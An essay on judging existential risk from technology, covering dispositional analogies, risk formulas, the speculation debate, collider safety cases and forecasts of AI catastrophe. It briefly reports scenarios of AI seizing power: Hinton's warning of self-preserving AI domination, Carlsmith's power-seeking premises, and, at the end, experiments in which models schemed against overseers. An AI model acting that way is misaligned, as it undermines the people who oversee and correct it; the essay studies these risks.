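A *mask* blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place. For example, a glass in thick packing material would not break if struck, although it seems as fragile as ever.

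A *fink* removes the disposition at the moment something would trigger it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that makes the wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live now, but it would not conduct if touched.

A *mimicker* produces the effect without the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if someone who hates styrofoam heard the sound and tore the dish apart.

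Some standard examples of dispositions involve hazards. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, describes one from Alexander Bird. A pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction, but boron rods slide into it when radioactivity rises and absorb the radiation. The pile keeps its disposition, but the rods prevent the chain reaction. Similarly, Kroll, in *Teleological Dispositions*, points out that a poison is disposed to kill even when someone who swallows it could take an antidote and live.

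These philosophers analyse dispositions in general, not existential threats, but the distinction extends naturally to safeguards. Guards around a store of engineered viruses act as a mask, because the viruses are as deadly as before and the danger returns if the guards leave. A weapon that wiped its own firing circuits whenever an unauthorised person tried to use it would contain a fink. A safeguard can also change a technology permanently. David Lewis notes in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Similarly, a laboratory that altered a virus so that it could no longer spread would not need to rely on guards.

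It is less clear whether the self-disabling weapon is dangerous at all. The philosopher Sungho Choi argues that an object is not fragile if its own make-up would remove its fragile structure whenever somebody struck it, though several others disagree. By analogy, a built-in fail-safe might make a weapon safe, whereas an external one would only protect people from a dangerous weapon. In practice, how easily somebody could remove the fail-safe probably matters more.

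The idea of a mimicker helps with the case of the bicycle bell that led to a permanent tyranny. Lewis suggested that a fragile thing must be disposed to break through a direct and standard process, which would exclude the styrofoam dish. A bell has no standard way of causing tyranny, so on this account it is not a threat even if ringing it leads to one. Nor is a harmless machine that frightens a rival country into starting a nuclear war. But it is not always obvious which processes are standard. If new weapons regularly frighten rivals into war, that begins to look like one of the standard ways weapons cause harm.

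Choi and another philosopher, Lars Gundersen, deny that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed only to break when struck *without the packing*. For threats, specifying the conditions seems to settle this dispute easily. It is true both that the uranium pile is disposed to explode if nobody inserts the rods and that it is not disposed to explode with the rods working, just as the first machine has both a 65% and a 5% risk under different conditions.

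Listing every possible interference is harder. Some philosophers define fragility as a disposition to break when struck, other things being equal. But Schrenk reports that the list of things that might interfere could be infinite, and that all they have in common is that they stop the effect. If we exclude them for that reason, we are saying only that a glass would break if struck unless it didn't break. The word "sufficiently" could make Bostrom's hypothesis empty in the same way. A useful statement of a conditional threat therefore has to name the safeguards assumed to be absent, even if the list is incomplete.

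Another approach is to treat dispositions as a matter of degree. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases where it is struck. A packed glass still counts as fragile, because it has no packing in most of those cases. But it is hard to say what "proportion" means when there are infinitely many possible cases. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, instead uses networks of causes with probabilities attached, and argues that they can handle masks, finks and mimickers. The invented machine is a very simple network of this kind, in which building and response affect the chance of catastrophe. Probabilities seem more useful than a plain yes or no for existential threats, because most safeguards work only some of the time.

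### Danger as a relation

Whether a technology is dangerous probably depends on its surroundings, not only on the technology itself. A key can lose its power to open a front door when somebody changes the lock, even though the key is the same. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argues that many dispositions depend on surroundings in this way, and gives vulnerability as an example. When people call arsenic poisonous, they usually mean poisonous to humans, and a technology is likewise dangerous to particular people in particular circumstances.

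Nielsen once thought that physics and the existing level of technology determined whether there were any "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, easily executed ways to cause immense destruction. He later decided this was too simple. Whether a new pathogen can cause a pandemic depends, for example, on how well people's immune systems can already make antibodies against it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes a similar point about Bostrom's urn, arguing that the colour of a ball depends on which balls came out before it. Easily made nuclear weapons would be much less dangerous to people who already lived far apart or had buildings that could withstand the explosions.

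The essay argues that faster progress in many areas could make the world safer, because the antidote to a danger would be more likely to arrive in time. This assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote, but nobody knows whether that is true. An antidote is also no use if the danger first destroys the people who would have invented it.

A common way to represent the relation divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Benthall (2026) gives the formula R = H × E × V in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. H is the probability of the hazard, such as the release of a virus, E is the value of what it could reach, such as human lives, and V is how vulnerable those lives are to it. If everybody is immune, V is zero, so there is no risk however deadly the virus would otherwise be.

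Benthall uses the formula to question warnings about AI. If AI helped somebody design a virus that killed everyone, the direct hazard would be the virus, and if AI set off nuclear weapons, it would be the weapons. He finds it odd that these scenarios cause alarm about AI instead of about underinvestment in epidemiology and nuclear disarmament. He adds that if such a virus is feasible, people might eventually make it without AI.

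He is right that reducing people's vulnerability may sometimes be better than restricting AI, but this doesn't rule out AI as a threat. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* follows much the same path from an AI model to a biological attack, and labels the model's capabilities as the hazard and the release as the event. Both descriptions fit the same chain of causes. Timing can also matter a lot. Bostrom notes that even a month's delay could be important if a technology carries a significant risk every month until defences exist. If the monthly risk is 1%, a virus that arrives a year earlier, with defences no sooner, adds a risk of about 11%.

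Benthall's argument also doesn't cover every scenario. He mentions Geoffrey Hinton's warning that an AI might dominate humanity out of its own survival instinct, without anyone using it as a tool. In that case the AI would be the direct hazard, and we would have to ask how vulnerable people are to domination. Benthall thinks this is a question more for social scientists than for people who test language models.

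The three factors also help analyze the gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. She calls the risk of such a collapse accumulative, and the risk of an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, decisive. The small disruptions that she thinks could add up to a collapse include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, which people usually class as social or ethical problems rather than existential risks.

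In an accumulative catastrophe, the technology could contribute mainly by making society more vulnerable to other shocks. Suppose that a severe shock, such as a global harvest failure, has a 2% chance of happening each year, and that one such shock in a thousand would cause an irreversible collapse. If AI then weakens institutions and trust over several decades until one shock in ten would cause a collapse, the annual risk of collapse rises from one in 50,000 to one in 500, even though the shocks are no more common. Someone who looked only for a direct hazard would attribute a collapse to the harvest failure and overlook AI's contribution.

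This makes "if left unchecked" much harder to interpret. For a decisive catastrophe, the phrase refers to a fairly definite failure, such as the lack of a way to stop a takeover. In the accumulative case, there may be no single event to prevent and nobody responsible for prevention. A government could deal competently with every emergency it noticed and still leave an accumulative threat unchecked. Bostrom describes a similar problem in his "worse global warming" scenario, where millions of people each have an ordinary reason to do slight damage and the combined effect devastates civilisation.

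## Whether a technology can be judged before it exists

A conditional claim about a technology gives people a reason to act today only if its condition has some chance of coming true. The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann thinks that people who write about future technologies tend to forget this. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticises debates about nanotechnology, especially the hope that it would let people live indefinitely or operate machines by thought. He sees the same pattern in the ethics of biotechnology and neuroscience.

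Nordmann begins with a conditional that he calls perfectly legitimate: if we could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Someone then shortens this to the claim that anyone who doubts that research will soon conquer ageing is an accomplice to murder, and that we have a duty to support the research however unlikely it is to succeed. The shortened version treats a remote possibility in the "if" as a certainty by the "then", which Nordmann calls "foreshortening" the conditional.

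Extrapolation makes the step easy to miss. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients could spell out words through a brain-computer interface at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and at a similar rate of progress might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replies that nobody had shown that the trend would continue, or that spelling by concentrating was an early stage of transmitting thoughts.

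He thinks the habit is harmful because ethical concern is a scarce resource. While ethicists worried about machines that might one day read minds, doctors were already changing patients' moods by switching on electrodes deep in their brains. He also argues that we can't coherently imagine a human being improved as a whole, but that argument about enhancement doesn't apply to extinction, which is easy enough to imagine.

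Nordmann therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever says there is a threat. His model is the response to global warming. People first became convinced that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to stop it rather than calling for an ethics of life under water. He would ask why we should believe a particular promise now, rather than what the future will bring, and would start with the visions that researchers use to justify work that already has funding.

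Nordmann is right that we shouldn't treat a remote possibility as a certainty. But we can avoid that mistake and still discuss the possibility, by keeping the "if" and saying how likely it is. He tends to divide futures into credible and incredible ones, and most technologies that people call existential threats fall somewhere in between. His examples of foreshortening show how hard the division is to make. One is molecular manufacturing, which still does not exist. Another is the proposal to hold machines responsible under criminal law if they come to act more independently, which sounds much less far-fetched now that companies sell AI agents.

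### Replies, and the same charge against AI

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied a year later that speculation was not the real issue, and that ethicists should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, whether the problem is current or distant. She argued that refusing to discuss unlikely scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She added that, under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a sufficiently terrible outcome is worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely.

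This seems the right answer to the point about scarcity, since a scarce resource should go where it does the most good, and that depends only partly on likelihood. But Roache's approach requires at least a rough estimate of each scenario's likelihood, and Nordmann doubts that anyone has one.

Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, conceded more, agreeing that speculative scenarios were a poor subject for applied ethics, which needs a reasonably definite situation to judge. He thought they still deserved study, but as exploratory philosophy, which would first work out what anyone knows about the imagined future and how they know it. Nordmann came close to this view in a later commentary with Arie Rip. According to *From Nano to Quantum* (2025), they asked for a "reality check" on a technology's promises before any ethical discussion, partly because not everything physically possible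 is technically feasible. The three could probably agree to check the basis for a scenario before debating its ethics, but not on how many scenarios would pass.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied Nordmann's criticism to work on existential risk from AI. They examined how 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject made their imagined futures seem plausible. Many papers moved from AI to artificial general intelligence without properly defining it, and some assumed that machines would become conscious. Almost none discussed the chips, server farms, investment and political support that such a future would need. The review concludes that these scenarios are speculative "wishful worries" and that policymakers need not give them priority.

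The review gives good evidence that many papers contain careless arguments, but the conclusions of those arguments may still be true. Bareis and colleagues themselves say that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, so their verdict is stronger than their method supports. They searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, and acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in books and blogs. Their point about chips and server farms is useful because dependence on scarce equipment could slow AI down and gives governments something to control.

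The philosopher Seth Lazar takes the other side in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025). He accepts that predictions of how a technology will turn out overall are usually bad, and that much writing on existential risk wrongly assumes that the technology alone determines the result. He proposes the more modest question of which hazards would arise if today's systems gained abilities they could plausibly gain, in a society much like ours. He calls the range of futures we can understand in this way the "technological horizon". Answering the question doesn't require believing that the systems will gain those abilities, so the conclusions remain conditional.

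Lazar also rejects the claim that attention to future risks must take attention away from present harms. He says that whether it does is an empirical question, and that future risks may turn out to be more serious. Neither he nor Nordmann offers evidence about where attention goes. Lazar does give an example of anticipation working. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and they proposed remedies. He thinks this is why the harm so far has been smaller than their warnings might suggest. As with the Year 2000 bug, someone who looked only at the outcome could conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated.

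### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the difficulty behind this dispute in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Cities came to rely on cars before anyone understood how cars would affect them.

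Waiting to see a technology's consequences before judging it gives people more knowledge but less control. With cars, waiting did harm, but people could still build safer roads and cleaner engines afterwards. With an existential threat, the catastrophe that would prove the critics right would also leave nobody able to do anything about it. A government that always waited could therefore respond only to false alarms and to disasters that humanity survives.

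Waiting to judge a technology makes more sense if smaller accidents are likely to come before a catastrophe. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses may have a minor leak before a major one, and a regulator can learn from the minor leak. If an atomic bomb had been able to ignite the atmosphere, there would have been no smaller accident to learn from.

How long we can safely wait also depends on how quickly a technology spreads. Lazar thinks anticipation matters most when progress is fast, discoveries reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence them to some extent. He thinks AI meets all four conditions, but acknowledges that the speed at which discoveries reach the public is contentious. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that research often takes a long time to become products, which would leave more time to wait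 and see. Lazar answers that a new model can reach billions of people through a software update. Both can be right, since a hospital may take years to adopt a system that a search company installs overnight.

The dilemma also warns against acting early, because people who regulate a technology before they understand it may regulate the wrong thing. A rule based on the royal commission's main worry would have produced tarred roads and done nothing about crashes. Lazar accepts that the best strategy for technologies beyond the horizon is probably to gather more evidence before deciding. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) argues for matching the method of ethical assessment to the maturity of the technology, which is sensible as long as the technology matures slowly enough for the assessment to keep up.

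Leaving a technology alone is also a decision, and people often have to make it on poor evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. As with AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. Their judgement was qualitative and their superiors disputed it, but someone still had to decide whether to launch.

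### When a possibility is a reason

If we sometimes have to judge a technology in advance, we need to know how much evidence is enough. Nordmann accuses Bostrom of needing almost none. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as the opposite assumption. He concluded that it was important to consider the possibility that intelligent machines would be built within fifty years. Nordmann takes him to mean that we must take seriously anything we can't prove impossible. He compares this reasoning to that of creationists who demand equal standing because biologists have no absolute proof of evolution.

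The comparison is unfair to Bostrom. He said that the assumption that such machines would not exist by 2050 "could well" be false, which is a stronger claim than that they are conceivable. His caution has also held up better than Nordmann's disbelief. But Nordmann would be right about an argument that rested only on conceivability.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls these "mere possibility arguments". His main test for them, much like the one that ruled out the world-ending toaster, is whether an opposite possibility has equally good support. For example, acting might prevent a disaster, or *not* acting might cause one. If the support is equally good, neither possibility gives us a reason to act. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) reason in the same way about dropping a pencil in *Probing the Improbable*.

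A possibility passes the test only if there is a difference in the evidence, such as a mechanism that works in only one direction. Even then, Hansson looks for further reasons to take it seriously. He asks whether the action is new, so that we can learn little about it from past experience. He also asks whether the harm would lack natural limits in space and time, and whether the action disturbs a complex system, such as an ecosystem, that we don't know how to repair.

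Bostrom feared that self-replicating robots built with nanotechnology could destroy the biosphere, and he described a mechanism, since a machine that copies itself can spread without further help. Nanotechnology might also save the biosphere from a danger we haven't thought of. These would cancel out as bare possibilities, but nobody has described the unknown danger or how nanotechnology would avert it. The robots would also be new, with no obvious limit to their spread, and they would disturb the most complex system we depend on.

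So the fear passes Hansson's test, but this doesn't justify banning nanotechnology. Nordmann's distinction between what is physically possible and what anyone can build still applies, and a ban would give up likely benefits to avoid a machine that may never be feasible. For now, the argument supports finding out whether such a machine could work, which is a small effort compared with what is at stake. It would support restrictions if the machine looked feasible.

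### When the safety argument is wrong

If somebody does investigate and finds that the danger is negligible, we still have to decide how far to trust the result. Ord, as noted earlier, doubted that the Trinity physicists could trust theirs, and he and his co-authors had already expressed this kind of doubt as a formula.

A safety report may say that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, Ord and colleagues argue, it has told us only the chance of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. To get the overall chance, we have to include the possibility that it isn't:

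P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe occurs, and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A), the figure in the report, is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed.

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose too that a catastrophe would be unlikely even if there were a flaw, again with a chance of one in a thousand. Then

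P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. The total would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion, or even zero, so once that figure is low enough, further calculation of the same kind makes almost no difference to the total.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Studies of medical journals suggest that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many errors never lead to a retraction, though some retractions involve fraud. Hospital staff give about 1–2% of drug doses incorrectly, even though such mistakes can kill.

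Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error: one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo designers' model was flawed because it left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using an inadequate theory. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which keeps the planet warm, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

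If a report puts the danger at one in a billion, an unsuspected flaw could mean that the danger is much higher than reported, but there is hardly any room for it to be lower. When the estimate is moderate, a flaw could just as easily mean that the danger is lower. The correction for such flaws also matters much less for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

Another objection is that Ord and colleagues might be wrong. They reply that this changes little. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the estimate should still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

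The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have very little idea what it should be, and the figure of one in a thousand in their example is only an illustration. Finding a flaw in an argument for safety puts us back where we were before we heard the argument, so it isn't evidence of danger. A bad proof that dropping pencils is safe, for example, wouldn't make pencils more dangerous. The formula therefore can't replace Hansson's test. It should worry us only when we already had a reason to fear the technology and were relying on the argument to dismiss that reason.

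### The collider safety case

Ord and colleagues use particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, as their main example. Critics feared three disasters. The collisions might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They might create "strangelets", clumps of a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert the Earth into the same matter. Or they might create a black hole that would swallow the planet.

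The standard reassurance about colliders is the cosmic-ray argument. High-energy particles from space have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with far more energy than any collider can produce. The Moon and the stars are still there, so such collisions are presumably harmless. According to this argument, colliders do nothing new in Hansson's terms.

But cosmic-ray collisions are not quite the same as those in a collider. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving very fast and may pass straight through, while two beams that meet head-on can leave something almost at rest, with more time to do damage. An influential 1999 analysis addressed this difference for strangelets by considering cosmic rays that hit one another in open space, where slow strangelets could form, drift into new stars and destroy them. By comparing this possibility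 with how often stars explode, it put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State at less than two in a billion per year.

The analysis needed around 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The risk from a flaw would then exceed the published limit if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, were more than about one in 1.5 million.

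In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument that the experts had missed. Observers can only exist on planets that have survived, so our own survival is poor evidence that collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed. If collisions often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. The corrected risk was less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the previous estimate.

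The safety case for the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, was better argued. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against a black-hole disaster, with the second and third needed only if the earlier ones failed. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and already done their damage. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, but astronomers see dense stars of both kinds that have survived far longer than that would allow.

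Ord and colleagues praised this structure because independent arguments are unlikely to fail together, but they thought the report should not be the final word. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

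Such an argument seems to be available. The collider could make black holes only if gravity were far stronger at tiny distances than standard theory implies, and a flaw in the safety report would not make that more likely. But Ord and colleagues were right that somebody should have made the argument explicitly, and that people other than physicists should also have judged it.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano said in a talk that the probability of disaster is below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure applies only if the physics is right. Suppose there were a one in a billion chance that the argument was flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it was. The total would be about 10⁻¹⁸, which is still negligible but 10²² times Mangano's figure.

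The Large Hadron Collider has now run for years without harming anyone. Tegmark and Bostrom's point applies here too. Nobody would be left to record the result if the collider had killed everyone, so its record does not prove that it was safe, though people who judge threats by their outcomes may take it as proof. The old white dwarfs are better evidence, because if black holes had been destroying them, we would have survived to notice that they were missing.

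## Forecasting existential risk from the present

Forecasters can't estimate existential risk by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because humanity has never gone extinct. The technology also changes while people are forecasting it. The largest forecasting tournament on existential risk took its last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. And if a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. Bostrom remarked that a bet on extinction could never pay out. Anyone able to check a forecast of survival will find that it came true, however dangerous the world has been.

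Survivorship also biases the historical record. Imagine a thousand planets whose inhabitants all invent the same machine. Whether it kills everyone on 900 of the planets or on only one, the surviving historians will find no extinction in their past. They can therefore infer little from a clean record about how dangerous the machine was, though philosophers disagree about how little. The bias mainly affects disasters that leave few or no observers. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of historians, so the absence of one since 1945 is real evidence about how likely such a war was, but much weaker evidence about extinction.

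### Surveys of AI researchers

Expert opinion is the simplest substitute for a frequency. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

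The question sets no deadline and combines two outcomes. Someone who expected machines to take over government peacefully and permanently could answer 50% without expecting anyone to die. The 5% is therefore closer to an estimate of existential catastrophe than of extinction, though people often quote it as the chance that AI will kill everyone.

The answers also depend on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer before the event fell between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which made it partly about what would happen if nobody intervened.

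The format of the answer can also greatly change people's estimates. In a survey of the general public, estimates of extinction risk given as odds, such as one in a million, were about six orders of magnitude lower than those given as percentages. A reader pointed this out in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but that experts with settled views were probably less susceptible. The reader answered that even a much smaller effect could lower superforecasters' figures a thousandfold and experts' figures ten-thousandfold. Nobody in the exchange knew of a test of this effect on experts.

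AI researchers may also lack some of the expertise needed to estimate the risk of extinction. They know a lot about what AI might be able to do, but much less about how epidemics spread or how governments respond to emergencies, and the estimate depends on all of these. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This is good evidence that the worry is widespread, but it doesn't show how large the researchers think the risk is, since someone could support a slowdown at a risk of 1% or 50%.

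### A tournament for forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts about politics and economics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams, and had to write down their reasons. The table gives each group's median final forecast. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000.

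| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

These definitions are easier to judge than "existential catastrophe", but they exclude a permanent dictatorship that leaves most people alive. The figures for AI come from only about 30 AI experts. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 is one in a million, which is so low that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning probably matters more than the estimate itself, as with the collider safety reports.

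Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which pays people for predicting what the other forecasters will say. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Better judges may worry less, but the scores may also partly reflect how well the superforecasters know one another. They owed their higher scores to predicting one another well, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

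Four months of discussion changed few minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuasive arguments. Superforecasters thought that killing everyone would be very hard because millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. More worried participants replied that an AI could use many methods, including engineered viruses and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier to do without being proved wrong when the answer is decades away. They support this explanation with their finding that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

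Some participants gave more mundane explanations. They had to argue through comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and replies could take more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were not a random sample.

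The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a study that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds, but one of the best they found could be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

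Some skilled forecasters give higher figures. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared this with the tournament's 2.13% for catastrophe. The events differ, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, and only 13 people contributed to Samotsvety's estimate. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that forecasting skill alone does not lead people to similar estimates.

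### How the tournament's early questions turned out

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI. Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across the four questions, the average probability given to what happened was 24.6% among experts and 9.7% among superforecasters.

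The superforecasters did worse on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate every technology. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue, but the median forecast was considerably more accurate than those of most individuals.

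The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but they found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

### Breaking the forecast into steps

Some forecasters divide the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, instead of guessing the overall chance directly. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the best-known example, considers catastrophe by 2070. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

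| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and is highly capable, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build a dangerous version that looks attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power and cause enormous damage | 65% |
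| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%, as *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes. Other philosophers and forecasters who reviewed the report used the same premises and reached estimates from far below 1% to more than 75%.

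Raising each of Carlsmith's first five figures by ten percentage points increases the overall probability to 12%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to 1.8%. Two people could therefore find each other's answers reasonable at every step and still reach overall probabilities that differ by a factor of about seven.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps is sound arithmetic, but people tend to misjudge the steps. A common objection is that the method makes almost any event look unlikely. The fourth premise, for instance, concerns the probability that deployed systems will seek power, given that making them safe has already proved very hard. Someone who pictures an average world instead will give too low a figure, and the same mistake at several steps makes the final probability much too low. People can also estimate too high, because a story told in vivid steps can seem more plausible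 than it is.

Splitting the question also doesn't help if people choose the steps to fit an answer they already have. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four components and describes its figures for them as rough guesses, loosely linked to the totals experts had given publicly. "P(doom)" is the common nickname for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. This is a reasonable way for economists to explore scenarios, but the components provide no independent evidence for the totals.

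### Stories in which humanity survives

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne examine how humanity might survive AI. Their argument for a threat has two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. The first is false if the science proves too hard or people ban the research. The second is false if powerful AI's goals lead it to leave us alone, or if people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

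They treat these four possibilities as layers of protection, any one of which would be enough. The chance of destruction is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the previous ones failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 90% it is one in 10,000, and at 10% it is about 66%.

The three philosophers think the most optimistic figures are hard to defend, because each layer has its own difficulty. For example, a ban would have to hold everywhere despite the rewards for breaking it, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful must be more than 75% confident in the remaining two layers to keep the total below 5%.

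This makes it harder for sceptics to criticise every story of destruction without explaining why they expect humanity to survive. But the estimate covers a few thousand years, and "destroy" includes a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy, so we can't compare 5% directly with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 or the tournament's for 2100.

In *Defending Alignment*, one of several replies published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Svarc (2025) objected that the paper had not shown that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity, since states also have conflicting goals but do not always destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that states deter each other partly because they are comparably strong, and humans might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They added that even states could cause an extinction over thousands of years.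 This is a fair answer to the comparison with states, but they still have to show that AI would have goals that conflict so severely with human survival. The experiments they cite, in which AI models schemed against their overseers, make the worry more credible, though scheming in a test falls far short of destroying humanity.

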